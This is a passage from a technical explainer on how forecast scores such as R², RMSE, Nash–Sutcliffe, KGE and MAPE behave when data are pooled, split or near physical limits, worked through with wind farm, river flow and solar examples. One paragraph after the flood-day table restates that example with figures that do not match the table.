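The pooled RMSE always lies between the RMSEs of the parts, because the pooled MSE is a weighted average of the parts' MSEs. The pooled R² is generally not a weighted average of the parts' R² values. The wind farm's two values, −1 and 0.36, average −0.32, and no weighted average of them could reach the pooled value of 0.921.

Calculating the overall R² from the parts therefore takes more information than pooling RMSEs. The reader also needs the number of cases in each part and the mean and standard deviation of its observations. For the calm hours these are 4, 5 and 3.54, so the sum of squared distances from the mean is 4 × 3.54² = 50, and an R² of −1 means the squared errors total 100. For the windy hours they are 4, 80 and 18.71, which give squared distances of 1,400 and squared errors of 900. The gap between the two means adds 11,250 to the squared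 distances, so the overall R² is 1 − 1,000/12,700 = 0.92. Anyone who publishes R² separately for seasons or sites should print these three numbers next to it.

If a score is a plain average over cases, as the MSE is, its value for the combined data is the average of its values for the parts, weighted by the number of cases in each. According to Klotz and colleagues, this holds for most of the usual scores for probabilistic forecasts.

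Scoring a long record in short windows has the same effect. A month usually contains less variation than a year, so monthly R² tends to be lower than yearly R² for the same forecasts. Low monthly scores alongside a good annual score do not by themselves mean that the model is faulty.

### Keeping the reference fixed

If the trouble comes from recalculating the mean and the variance for every subset, the obvious remedy is to calculate them once. Klotz and colleagues call this version the low-effort NSE, or LENSE:

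LENSE = 1 − (MSE of the part) / (variance of the observations in a fixed reference period)

Because the denominator is the same for every part, LENSE is only a rescaled MSE, and the overall value always falls between the values for the parts. With all eight hours as the reference, the variance is 12,700 / 8 = 1,587.5:

| Hours | RMSE | R² | LENSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | −1 | 0.98 |
| Windy | 15 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
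| All eight | 11.18 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The calm hours have the better LENSE because their errors were a third the size of those in the other half. Their R² is worse, at −1, because a forecast of 5 in every calm hour would have been more accurate. An operator planning reserve power cares about the size of the errors, while a developer deciding which hours need a better model should notice the negative R².

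Klotz and colleagues suggest using the training period as the reference because it does not change when new data arrive. They do not offer LENSE as a replacement for the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, and they warn against treating LENSE values as "more true".

They then compared the two scores for 531 river basins, using streamflow simulations from a group of long short-term memory networks, a type of neural network for sequences. LENSE tended to be lower than the ordinary score, except in the basins where the model did best, where the differences were tiny.

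The algebra shows where the difference comes from. For any one basin, both scores use the same MSE, so

(1 − LENSE) / (1 − R²) = variance in the test period / variance in the training period

This ratio would be the same for any model scored on the same rivers and periods, because it depends only on the river's flow. Where LENSE was lower, the flow must have varied more in the test period than in the training period.

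In one arid basin, the ordinary score was above 0.7 over the whole test period but below zero in four of the separate years, and below −0.5 in two of those. Someone reading only the yearly scores would conclude that the model had failed in those years. LENSE varied much less, which suggests that the yearly scores were low largely because the river hardly changed in those years, which made the mean an extremely good forecast.

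In the same basin, the ordinary score also erred in the other direction. In the year with the worst LENSE (−0.5 or lower), the ordinary score was above zero and did not stand out. Flow probably varied a lot that year, which made the reference easy to beat and hid a poor simulation.

### A higher R² with a higher RMSE

R² and RMSE always rank forecasts of the same data in the same order, but they can rank forecasts of different data in different orders. At the wind farm, for example, the forecasts for the windy hours are better by R² but worse by RMSE, because both values are higher.

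The contradiction causes more trouble in a comparison of two models. Suppose model A forecasts only the four windy hours and is off by 10 in each. Its RMSE is 10 and its R² is 1 − 400 / 1,400 = 0.71. Model B is the original forecaster, scored on all eight hours.

| Model | Hours scored | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Windy | 10 | 0.71 |
| B | All eight | 11.18 | 0.92 |
| B | Windy | 15 | 0.36 |

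A paper that reported only the first two rows could present B as better on R² or A as better on RMSE. The last row allows a direct comparison because it scores B on the same hours as A, and there B is worse on both metrics.

Chen works out when this happens. Let model A have squared errors E(A) on a set of cases, and let model B have squared errors E(B) on that set plus an equal number of new cases. Model B has both the higher RMSE and the higher R² exactly when

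2·E(A) < E(B) < E(A) × S(larger set) / S(smaller set)

The left inequality is the condition for RMSE to rise, with a 2 because the larger set has twice as many cases. The right inequality is the condition for R² to rise, so the variance of the observations has to grow by a larger factor than the MSE. In the example, 800 < 1,000 < 3,629. The variance grows from 350 to 1,587.5, a factor of 4.5, while the MSE grows from 100 to 125, a factor of 1.25.

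Chen took up the question after a study of surface water velocity reported that one model had both a higher Nash–Sutcliffe score and a higher RMSE than another. Chen's two demonstrations, which use records from the Yufeng No. 2 stream in Taiwan, show that changing the dataset can raise the score without improving accuracy. This can happen without anyone choosing cases dishonestly, for example when a longer test period includes a storm.

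Two values of R² should be compared only if they come from the same cases. Using the same public dataset does not guarantee this, because authors often drop missing values, nights or dry days differently.

### Should hydrologists give up the score?

In 2025 Williams published a paper titled *Friends don't let friends use NSE or KGE for hydrologic model accuracy evaluation*. KGE is the Kling–Gupta efficiency, another popular score in hydrology, which combines three comparisons:

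KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (s_f/s_o − 1)² + (f̄/ō − 1)²)

where r is the correlation, s_f and s_o are the standard deviations of the forecasts and observations, and f̄ and ō are their means. As Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, summarize the argument, both scores confound the accuracy of a model with the variability of the flow, and hydrologists should use error measures such as RMSE and MAE instead.

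Moving the calm and windy averages further apart raises R² without changing any forecast error. KGE changes similarly. For the wind farm, it is −0.16 in the calm hours, 0.40 in the windy hours and 0.82 overall.

In their 2026 reply, Clark and colleagues agree that Williams raises valid concerns and that hydrologists often use these scores without enough critical interpretation, but they object to the remedy Williams recommends. One of their objections is that Williams pays little attention to earlier research on how to evaluate hydrological models. Even if that criticism is fair, it does not show that the recommendation is wrong.

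The strongest objection is that RMSE also mixes accuracy with variability. A forecaster who knows only the average output in each condition could forecast 5 in every calm hour and 80 in every windy one. The RMSE of a constant forecast at the mean equals the standard deviation of the observations, so it would be 3.54 in the calm hours and 18.71 in the windy ones. The RMSE is about five times larger in strong wind, although the forecaster has no skill in either condition. Similarly, a map of RMSE over many rivers would mostly show which rivers are large and changeable, just as a map of Nash–Sutcliffe scores partly shows for which rivers it is easy to beat the mean.

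Clark and colleagues also argue that the familiar scores support standardized tests, in which researchers can compare models consistently. For one river and one fixed period, this argument favours neither R² nor RMSE, because both rank the models the same way. The argument matters when someone wants a single summary for hundreds of rivers. The RMSEs would first need a common scale, as with wind farms of different sizes, and dividing each by the standard deviation of its river's flow gives a ratio that determines R².

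Williams has the stronger argument for a single site, where a user needs to know how large the errors are, which R² does not measure. Clark and colleagues have the stronger argument for comparisons between sites, although they show only that RMSE does not solve the problem there, not that R² is reliable. Reporting the RMSE with the standard deviation of the observations adds only one number and shows the reader both the size of the errors and how they compare with the variation in the observations.

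### When a few days decide the score

R² also changes with the period because a handful of days can determine the score, even if the river and the model stay the same. Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, studied a large sample of catchments and found that both the Nash–Sutcliffe and the Kling–Gupta scores had substantial sampling uncertainty, which is the amount by which a score would change if the record covered different years. They traced it to the heavy-tailed distribution of the squared errors, in which most errors are small and a very few are enormous.

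As an extreme example, suppose a river flows at 1 cubic metre per second on 99 days and at 100 on the day of a flood. The squared distances from the mean flow add up to 9,703, and the flood day accounts for 9,606 of that.

| Forecast for the flood day | Forecast for the other 99 days | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 (exactly right) | 0.96 |
| 80 | 2 (double the true flow) | 0.95 |
| 50 | 1 (exactly right) | 0.74 |
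| 1 | 1 (exactly right) | −0.01 |

Suppose a river has the same flow on 99 days out of 100 and floods on the other day, at about 100 times that flow. A forecast that gets the flood right but predicts double the actual flow on the other 99 days has an R² of about 0.99. A forecast that gets those 99 days right but predicts the usual flow on the day of the flood has an R² of about 0. If the record ended the day before the flood, every observation would be the same and R² would be undefined.

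Real rivers are less extreme, but dry ones come closest. *Development of a large-sample watershed-scale hydrometeorological data set for the contiguous USA* (2015), which set a benchmark for models of American rivers, reports that single days accounting for a large share of the total error are more common in arid basins with little snow and become rarer as more water is stored in snow. Meltwater arrives over weeks, whereas one thunderstorm can bring much of a dry basin's flow for the year.

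#### Measuring the uncertainty

Forecasters can estimate the uncertainty in a score by resampling the record. The free R package *gumboot* (Clark and Shook, 2025) does this with the block bootstrap that WMO suggests for daily scores, but it resamples whole water years, which start in October, instead of three-day blocks. By default, it builds 1,000 artificial records as long as the original and estimates the uncertainty as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of their scores.

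If a ten-year record contains one great flood, the chance that an artificial record resampled from it leaves out that year is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Roughly a third of the scores would therefore exclude the flood, and the range would be wide. A wide range is appropriate because a ten-year record with one flood gives little evidence of how the model will handle the next one. No resampling method can show the effect of a flood larger than any in the record.

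How much this uncertainty matters depends on the comparison. Clark and colleagues (2021) concluded that researchers must quantify it before they use a score to justify a model or rank competing ones. Several of the same researchers later found it less of an obstacle when comparing a model with something much simpler. In *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty*, Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026) used KGE to score the US National Water Model and 17 simple benchmarks on about 4,900 American basins. The benchmarks included the average flow for each calendar day, and rainfall scaled by the share of it that normally reaches the river. They used gumboot to calculate a range for each score.

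The model beat the best benchmark in about 70 per cent of the basins used to tune it and in a little over half of the others. In 60 to 75 per cent of the basins, depending on the group, the two ranges did not overlap, so it was clear which performed better despite the uncertainty. When the researchers repeated the comparison with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, the model did better in 79 per cent of the tuning basins and 63 per cent of the others. They found this somewhat surprising, because its developers had tuned it on KGE.

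Gründemann and colleagues picked the best of the 17 benchmarks for each basin using scores from the test years, which gives the benchmarks an advantage because nobody could know those scores in advance. They also compared the model's range of scores with the benchmark's, although the same floods affect both. Calculating the difference between the two scores within each artificial record would probably show a difference for some of the pairs whose ranges overlap.

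Their maps are also relevant to the dispute over Williams's proposal. The model scored lowest in the dry centre of the country, but the basins where a simple calendar-based benchmark beat it only partly overlapped with that area. Clusters of them were in the Appalachian region, where the model scored higher. A model can therefore score respectably in a wet basin and still do worse than the benchmark, and a low score in a dry basin can come from a river that is hard to predict.

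## How do physical limits distort bias, RMSE and R²?

A forecast within the physical limits cannot be too low when a wind farm produces nothing, or too high when it runs at full capacity. The bias therefore depends heavily on which hours the forecaster includes, and the usual way of removing impossible forecasts can also add bias. Limits also restrict how much the observations can vary, which limits how high R² can be for a given RMSE.

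### Hours that end at a limit

Suppose a forecaster predicts 10 per cent of capacity on many similar evenings, and the output is 0 on half of them and 20 per cent on the other half. The forecast is calibrated, meaning that the outcomes average the forecast value, and its bias is zero. But taken separately, the evenings that ended at 0 have a bias of +10 percentage points, and those that ended at 20 have a bias of −10. The forecaster could not have corrected either bias, because the evenings looked alike beforehand.

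The wind farm's eight hours include a small example of this. The forecast was 5 in both hour 1 and hour 3, and the output was 0 in hour 1 and 10 in hour 3. Hour 1 looks like an over-forecast on its own, but the output over the two hours averaged 5, which matches the forecast.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, makes the argument with supermarket sales. No forecast of sales is below zero, so the items that sold nothing on a given day were all "unavoidably over-forecasted". The opposite happens at the top, because very high sales often come from items with a somewhat lower expected rate that had a lucky day. Tichy's remedy is to group the cases by forecast and then compare each group's average outcome with its forecast:

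| Forecast | Hours | Output | Mean output | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 3 | 0, 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2, 4 | 5, 5 | 5 | +5 |
| 65 | 5, 8 | 50, 80 | 65 | 0 |
| 75 | 6 | 90 | 90 | −15 |
| 85 | 7 | 100 | 100 | −15 |

One or two hours per row is far too few for a conclusion, and a real evaluation would group nearby forecasts. Even so, the forecasts of 10 or less were too high by 2.5 on average, and the others were too low by 7.5. The calm and windy hours had the same average errors, so the pattern there is not just a result of sorting by outcome.

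A limit makes the errors one-sided in every case, but selecting extreme outcomes also distorts scores for unbounded quantities. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 observations with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew the true mean of each observation's distribution, and another added 2.5 to it.

| Forecast | MSE, all cases | MSE, largest 5% of observations |
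|---|---|---|
| True mean | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| True mean plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The exaggerated forecast has the lower error when only extreme cases are scored. In this simulation, the true mean averages a third of the observed value. When the observation is 2, the good forecast therefore averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, and the exaggerated forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. A grid operator who reviews forecasts only after a wind farm has stopped producing would likewise favour a forecaster who always predicts almost nothing.

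Calibrated forecasts should also be at a limit much less often than observations are, because a forecast of 0 is calibrated only if the output is always 0 when the forecaster issues it. Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS forecasts completely clear and completely overcast skies too rarely and intermediate amounts of cloud too often. They attribute this to training on squared error, which favours smooth forecasts. For example, if the sky is always either clear or overcast, with equal probability, a forecast of 50 per cent cloud is never correct but has an RMSE of 50 percentage points, compared with 71 for a forecast of either limit.

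### Clipping impossible forecasts

Forecasters often clip impossible forecasts, replacing them with the nearest physical limit. Clipping never makes an individual error larger. For example, if a quantity cannot be negative and the forecast is −4, the observation must be at or above 0, so raising the forecast to 0 brings it closer. Clipping therefore cannot raise the MAE or RMSE, or lower R².

It can create bias, though. Suppose the output is 0 in two hours and the forecasts are −4 and +4:

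| Treatment | Forecasts | Bias | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4, +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Clip at 0 | 0, +4 | +2 | 2.83 |
| Discard the impossible forecast | +4 | +4 | 4 |

Before clipping, the two errors cancelled. Clipping removes the negative error and leaves the positive one, so the new bias is half the average size of the original errors. This holds for any unbiased forecasts when the observation is exactly at the limit.

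McGlinchey and Mason (2021), in *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy*, work out what happens further from the limit. Their subject is privacy: a statistical office adds random noise to a figure, such as a census count, to protect individuals, and must then deal with negative results. For noise with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and an average size of b, clipping at zero gives

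Bias = (b/2)·e^(−q/b)

where q is the true value. The alternative of drawing new noise until the result is possible gives a larger bias, (q + b)/(2e^(q/b) − 1). With noise of average size 4:

| True value | Bias after clipping | Bias after redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The bias from clipping shrinks quickly as the true value moves away from the limit, so it matters for a wind farm in calm weather but hardly at all at half capacity. McGlinchey and Mason also prove that no other rule for making the noisy value non-negative removes the bias for every true value. When the true value is 0, a non-negative result can average 0 only if it is always 0. But Laplace noise can turn a true value of 0 into any number, so the rule would have to turn every number into 0, which would bias the result for every positive true value.

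#### Correct the bias first, then clip

If a forecast needs both a bias correction and clipping, the order matters. The earlier wind-farm forecast was always 20 points too high, so subtracting 20 from every value makes it perfect. If it is clipped first, its two impossible values, 110 and 120, become 100, and the bias falls from +20 to +16.25. Subtracting 20 then leaves errors of −10 and −20 at those two points, because clipping removed the information about how far above 100 the forecasts had been. Clipping alone raises R² from 0.75 to 0.80 but lowers the squared correlation from 1 to 0.98.

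*SwAIther-Precip* (2026) corrects AIFS rainfall forecasts over Switzerland and adds local detail. It clips all negative values in the forecasts to zero before its own model corrects them. It describes the negative values as occasional numerical artefacts, and if that is right, clipping them loses little information.

The order of clipping and averaging also matters when a forecast consists of several possible outcomes. Suppose a model gives −6 and +2 as equally likely values for rainfall. Averaging first gives −2, which clips to 0. Clipping first gives 0 and 2, which average to 1. If the real outcomes are 0 and 2, equally likely, only clipping first is unbiased.

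Statisticians can also build a lower limit of zero into a probability distribution. A censored distribution moves all the probability below zero to zero, as clipping does, while a truncated one removes it and rescales the rest, as redrawing does. *Machine learning-based probabilistic forecasting of solar irradiance in Chile* (2024) prefers censoring because it allows a positive probability of exactly zero and so works at night. With truncation, someone would have to specify the daylight hours for each location.

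#### Clipping and totals

Clipping negative amounts of water to zero increases the total. *Impact of numerical choices on water conservation in the E3SM Atmosphere Model*, a study of a US climate model, lists this among the sources of error in the model's water budget and recommends "mass-conserving fixers", which restore the correct total. Suppose the forecasts for three areas are −2, 6 and 4 mm of rain, a total of 8 mm. Clipping raises the total to 10 mm, and multiplying the clipped values by 0.8 brings it back to 8 mm. This removes the bias that clipping added, but not any bias in the original total.

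The same problem can affect the values that forecasts are checked against. The standard methods for blending observations and model runs into an analysis assume bell-shaped distributions. Riedel, Wieringa and Anderson (2025), in *Exploring bounded nonparametric ensemble filter impacts on sea ice Data Assimilation*, warn that this assumption can bias the results when the distributions have another shape. Sea-ice cover, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent, is a clear example of a quantity with this problem. Wieringa, Riedel and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and categorized*, tested blending methods for it in a simplified ice model.

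If four model runs have ice covers of 0, 2, 4 and 10 per cent and a new observation lowers each by 3 points, they become −3, −1, 1 and 7, with a mean of 1. Clipping the negative values to zero gives 0, 0, 1 and 7, with a mean of 2. A correct forecast of 1 per cent would then have an error of −1 point when compared with this clipped mean as the analysis.

#### Limits inside the training

Instead of clipping finished forecasts, modellers can apply the limit during training. In the revised AIFS, Moldovan and colleagues set negative rainfall values to zero before calculating the training error. Without this step, a model has to produce exactly zero over a dry region to avoid an error. It usually misses slightly in both directions, and clipping afterwards removes the negative values but leaves the positive ones as spurious drizzle. With the limit in training, any negative number counts as a perfect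 forecast of no rain.

The earlier version of AIFS, whose output was clipped afterwards, forecast light rain of less than 1 mm too often. Moldovan and colleagues retrained the new model without its built-in limit to find out how much the limit helped. For summer 2023, the retrained model's rainfall skill was about the same as the earlier version's, so the limit explains most of the improvement. They used a rainfall score that separates dry days from light and heavy rain, so the gain in RMSE could differ.

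A drawback of the method is that a negative output where it actually rained gives training no information about how to improve, because small changes to that output still end up as zero. Moldovan and colleagues plan to test functions that avoid this.

### A ceiling on the variance

A quantity that stays between two limits cannot vary without limit. If its minimum is m, its maximum is M and its mean is μ, then

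Variance ≤ (M − μ)(μ − m)

This is the Bhatia–Davis inequality, and it has a short proof. For any observation o within the limits, neither M − o nor o − m is negative, so their product is not negative either. Multiplying out and averaging over all the observations gives

(M + m)μ − Mm − average of o² ≥ 0

The variance is the average of o² minus μ². Substituting this and rearranging gives the inequality. The variance reaches the ceiling only if every observation is at one limit or the other.

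On a scale from 0 to 100, the ceiling is μ(100 − μ). It is highest when the mean is 50 and shrinks towards both ends, so the same RMSE of 11.18 (an MSE of 125) allows very different values of R²:

| Mean of the observations | Largest possible variance | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.95 |
| 20 or 80 | 1,600 | 0.92 |
| 5 or 95 | 475 | 0.74 |
| 2 or 98 | 196 | 0.36 |
| 1 or 99 | 99 | −0.26 |

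A cloud forecast for a desert with a mean cover of 5 per cent therefore cannot reach an R² of 0.8 with this RMSE, no matter how the cloud is distributed over the days. The wind farm's mean of 42.5 gives a maximum variance of 2,443.75. Its actual variance, 1,587.5, is about two thirds of that because its output was well away from the limits in several hours.

The inequality also gives a quick check on published results. The variance cannot exceed a quarter of the squared range, so R² cannot exceed 1 − 4x², where x is the RMSE as a share of capacity. An RMSE of 20 per cent of capacity therefore allows an R² of at most 0.84. If a paper reports that RMSE with an R² of 0.90, the R² is probably a squared correlation, or the two numbers come from different cases.

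For many quantities, the real variance is far below the maximum that the limits allow. Suppose a soil can hold between 0.05 and 0.45 cubic metres of water per cubic metre of soil, and a dry site averages 0.10. The maximum variance is (0.45 − 0.10) × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.0175, so an RMSE of 0.04 could give an R² as high as 0.91. If the soil moisture at that site has a standard deviation of only 0.03, the same RMSE gives an R² of −0.78.

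The inequality also holds for any finite record of river flow or rainfall if M is the largest observation. In the example of a river with one flood in 100 days, every observation was either the lowest or the highest flow, so the variance equaled its upper bound.

#### When R² is undefined

R² is undefined when every observation is at the same limit, as at a solar farm at night. By default, scikit-learn then returns 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for any others, but neither number measures skill.

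Nearly constant periods are more troublesome than exactly constant ones because R² can still be calculated. Suppose a wind farm produces nothing for 167 hours of a week and 1 per cent of capacity in the remaining hour, while the forecast is 1 per cent throughout. The RMSE is about 1 per cent of capacity, which is excellent, but R² is −167. If the other 51 weeks of the year each had an R² of 0.90, the average weekly R² would be −2.33.

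Leaving out the flat weeks avoids such values but also removes the calm weather from the evaluation. Klotz and colleagues' fixed reference variance and a single R² for the whole year both avoid such values without removing any weeks.

### What to divide the RMSE by

The wind farm's RMSE of 11.18 is 11 per cent of its capacity and 26 per cent of its mean output. Both figures are correct, and authors may call either one the normalized RMSE. Other divisors are also in use, and they disagree about whether the calm or the windy hours had the better forecasts:

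| RMSE divided by | Calm hours | Windy hours | All eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 5% | 15% | 11% |
| Range of the observations | 50% | 30% | 11% |
| Mean observation | 100% | 19% | 26% |
| Root mean square of the observations | 82% | 18% | 19% |
| Standard deviation of the observations | 141% | 80% | 28% |

Capacity is the only divisor that makes the calm hours look better, and the only one that does not depend on the sample. The observed range and the standard deviation share R²'s weakness of making the result for all eight hours better than the result for either half.

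Nie and colleagues divide the RMSE by the root mean square of the observations, which is the square root of the average of o². They chose it over the mean because it reflects both the level of the quantity and how much it varies. The square of this ratio is one minus the R² measured from zero, so the ratio has the same drawback as that score. The constant humidity forecast of 70 per cent, which had an R² of 0.98 measured from zero, has an error of only 14 per cent by this measure.

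Solar forecasters have published errors on so many scales that reviewers struggle to compare them. *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* (2021), a review of 180 papers on photovoltaic (PV) power, found at least 18 types of error metric and many papers that did not explain how they calculated theirs. According to the review, capacity is usually much larger than average output, so dividing an error by one rather than the other can change the result a great deal. If a solar farm's average output is 15 per cent of its capacity, an RMSE of 6 per cent of capacity is 40 per cent of average output.

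"Capacity" can also mean a farm's highest output in the training data, as it does in *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* (Zhang, Zandehshahvar and colleagues, 2024). If a farm had a poor first year, this divisor would be too small, so its normalised error would be too large and its later output could exceed 100 per cent of capacity.

### Percentage errors near zero

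The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by its own observation before averaging. The review of 180 papers lists it among the three most popular metrics for solar power, with RMSE and MAE. When observations are near a lower limit of zero, even small errors can produce very large percentages, and MAPE is undefined if any observation is exactly zero.

Excluding hour 1, when the output was zero, the wind farm's MAPE is 47 per cent. If the farm had produced 0.1 per cent of capacity in hour 1, the error for that hour would be 4,900 per cent and the MAPE for all eight hours would be 654 per cent. This happens even though the change in output is too small to matter and the other seven hours are the same.

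Leaving out the zeros gives a finite number, but it selects cases by their outcome. In the example of the calibrated forecast of 10, with outcomes of 0 and 20, removing the zeros leaves only the evenings when the output was 20, so the forecast appears too low every time, with a bias of −10. Leaving out hours with output below a small threshold has a similar effect, because forecasts are most often too high in those hours.

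MAPE also favours low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100 per cent of the observation, while one that is too high has no such limit. If the output is equally likely to be 5 or 95, a forecast of 50 has an expected percentage error of 474 per cent and a forecast of 5 has one of 47 per cent. RMSE is lower for the forecast of 50, at 45 compared with 64 for the forecast of 5.

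MAPE can refer to more than one formula. One version in the review divides every error by installed capacity, which makes it identical to the MAE as a share of capacity. By that formula, the wind farm's MAPE is 10 per cent.

### Night hours

At night, solar output is zero and everyone knows it in advance. Including those hours adds many perfect forecasts to the record, and the scores respond in different directions. Suppose a solar farm has twelve hours of daylight with a mean output of 40 per cent of capacity, a standard deviation of 20 and an RMSE of 10:

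| Score | Daylight only | All 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, share of capacity | 10% | 7% |
| RMSE, share of mean output | 25% | 35% |
| RMSE, share of root mean square output | 22% | 22% |
| R² | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Including night hours lowers the RMSE, because the same squared errors are spread over twice as many hours. But the RMSE rises as a share of mean output, because the mean halves while the RMSE falls by less than a third. R² improves, as it does with any predictable cycle. The ratio that Nie and colleagues use stays the same, because night hours add nothing to the squared errors or the squared observations, and the number of hours cancels out.

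Night hours make it hard to compare solar with wind. Zhang and colleagues forecast the output of 286 wind farms and 376 solar farms in the central United States up to 48 hours ahead. Averaged over all hours, their best model had a mean absolute error of 16.1 per cent of capacity for wind and 5.8 per cent for solar. If half the hours were dark and had no error, the solar figure for daylight would be about 11.6 per cent, so much of solar's apparent advantage comes from the nights.

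The same question arises for rainfall in dry weather. *SwAIther-Precip* removes maps on which more than 99.5 per cent of the points are dry from its training data, because the model can learn little from them. Removing them from the test data as well would probably raise the RMSE, and it would hide any drizzle that the model tends to produce on dry days.

### Scoring different conditions separately

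Scoring each season or kind of weather separately is one remedy for these distortions. In *Forecasting solar power output in Ibadan*, Urhuerhi, Udomboso and Sigauke (2025) estimated hourly sunlight at a site in Nigeria with separate models for the dry season, the wet season and the whole year. The normalized RMSE was 0.12 for the dry season, 0.27 for the wet season and 0.19 for the whole year. Cloud makes the wet season harder to estimate, and the yearly figure describes neither season well.

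Results that differ this much also make it easy to present a model favourably. The review of solar papers found that studies with longer test periods tended to report larger errors, and it found some evidence that authors had picked favourable days. It recommends testing on at least a full year of data.

Scoring each group separately leaves fewer cases in each and usually gives a lower R². Relative errors can also mislead, because the divisor changes from group to group. An RMSE of 50 watts per square metre is 8 per cent of a typical sunny value of 600 but 33 per cent of a value of 150 under thick cloud. Nie and colleagues found that a simple reference forecast had the largest relative errors under patchy cloud and intermediate ones under thick cloud. Some of the relative error under thick cloud may come from the small divisor.

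The groups should also be defined by something other than the outcome, such as the season, the time of day or the forecast itself. Grouping by outcome, for example "hours with output below 10 per cent", brings back the one-sided errors.

### Changing the scale

#### The clear-sky index

Solar forecasters can remove the daily and yearly cycles from output by dividing it by the output expected under a cloudless sky. This ratio, called the clear-sky index, is 0.3 when clouds have removed 70 per cent of the expected output. The upper limit on output changes with the sun's position, but the upper limit on the index stays near 1.

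Near sunrise and sunset, the clear-sky value that the index is divided by is close to zero, so small measurement errors produce extreme values of the index. Nie and colleagues therefore clip the index to between 0.05 and 1.5. Their reference forecast assumes that the index will not change, so it never falls below 5 per cent of the clear-sky value. If the clear-sky value at noon is 1,000 watts per square metre, the lowest possible forecast is 50, even if a storm has reduced the actual value to 20.

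Calculating the RMSE on the index also gives equal weight to errors that differ greatly in physical size. An index error of 0.2 is 200 watts per square metre at noon but only 10 when a clear sky would give 50. Nie and colleagues avoid this by using the index to make the reference forecast but calculating the RMSE in watts per square metre. Because the reference was in the same units, they could compare sites fairly. One hour ahead, the reference's relative error ranged from 0.19 in Nottingham to 0.38 in Akwatia.

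#### Logarithms and the logit

Hyndman's transformation for bounded quantities is known as the logit. On the logit scale, forecasting a humidity of 98 per cent when it is 99 is about the same error as forecasting 50 when it is 67. That may suit someone who forecasts fog, where the last few per cent matter most, but for most other users it makes trivial errors near the limits dominate the RMSE.

Observations exactly at a limit have no finite logit, and the adjustment chosen for them affects the score. For a forecast of 5 and an observation of 0, replacing the 0 with 1 gives an error of 1.65 on the logit scale, and replacing it with 0.1 gives 3.96. The second squared error is nearly six times as large for the same forecast. McGlinchey and Mason report similar trouble with plain logarithms. The method cannot handle a true value of 0, and if the noise on the logarithmic scale is large enough,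 the average after converting back is infinite.

A forecaster can fit a model on the transformed scale and convert the forecasts back before scoring them. This keeps the RMSE in ordinary units, but the conversion can introduce bias. If outputs of 50 and 90 per cent are equally likely, their logits are 0 and 2.20. The average logit, 1.10, converts back to 75 per cent, but the mean output is 70 per cent. Converting each outcome back before averaging gives 70. If the user wants the mean and not the median, averaging has to come after the conversion, just as it has to come after clipping.

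Models can also keep forecasts within the limits by using a bounded distribution. Zhang and colleagues fitted one model with a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, and another that estimates percentiles without assuming any distribution. With weather forecasts as inputs, the beta model had a mean absolute error of 18.7 per cent of capacity for wind and 6.3 per cent for solar, compared with 16.1 and 5.8 per cent for the percentile model. Without weather forecasts, the beta model was slightly better for solar, at 8.2 against 8.9 per cent, and slightly worse for wind. The models differ in much more than their treatment of limits, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the beta distribution, but weather forecasts clearly made a bigger difference than the choice between the two models.

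## Should a skewed, bounded quantity be scored by RMSE or by mean absolute error?

The choice depends on whether the user wants a forecast of the mean or the median of the possible outcomes. On average, RMSE is lowest for a forecast of the mean, and MAE is lowest for a forecast of the median. If the possible outcomes are distributed symmetrically, the mean and median are equal and the choice of score hardly matters. Near a physical limit, the outcomes are usually skewed, with a long tail on the side away from the limit, and the mean and median can be far apart.

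### Two forecasts for the same evening

Suppose that on many evenings that look alike beforehand, a wind farm has a 60 per cent chance of producing nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 50 per cent of its capacity. The forecaster therefore issues the same number each time. The mean outcome is 0.4 × 50 = 20 per cent of capacity, and the median is 0.

| Forecast | Error, calm evenings | Error, windy evenings | Bias | RMSE | MAE | R² |
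|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 20 | +20 | −30 | 0 | 24.5 | 24 | 0 |
| Median, 0 | 0 | −50 | −20 | 31.6 | 20 | −0.67 |

The forecast of 20 is better on RMSE, R² and bias, and the forecast of 0 is better on MAE. R² always ranks forecasts of the same data in the same order as RMSE.

The mean is the best constant forecast under squared error, as it was for the reference in R², because the MSE of a constant forecast x is the variance of the outcomes plus (x − mean)². Here the mean is 20 and the variance is 600, so the MSE is 600 for a forecast of 20 and 600 + 400 = 1,000 for a forecast of 0.

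Raising the forecast from 0 to 1 increases the absolute error by 1 on the 60 per cent of evenings that are calm and reduces it by 1 on the 40 per cent that are windy, so the mean absolute error rises by 0.2. Each further point up to 50 adds another 0.2. Raising a forecast reduces the mean absolute error only while the outcome is more likely than not to lie above the forecast, so the error is lowest at the median.

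The median forecast can therefore change abruptly. As the chance of wind rises from 10 to 49 per cent, the mean rises from 5 to 24.5 while the median stays at 0. At 51 per cent the median jumps to 50. The same happens at an upper limit. If the farm has a 60 per cent chance of full output and a 40 per cent chance of half output, the median is 100 and the mean is 80.

### Consistent scoring functions

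A score is consistent for a summary, such as the mean, if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing that summary. Gneiting (2009) set out the general theory in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, building on a 1985 paper by Murphy and Daan, who assumed that forecasters receive a "directive", such as an instruction to forecast the mean, and that the evaluator then picks a score to match.

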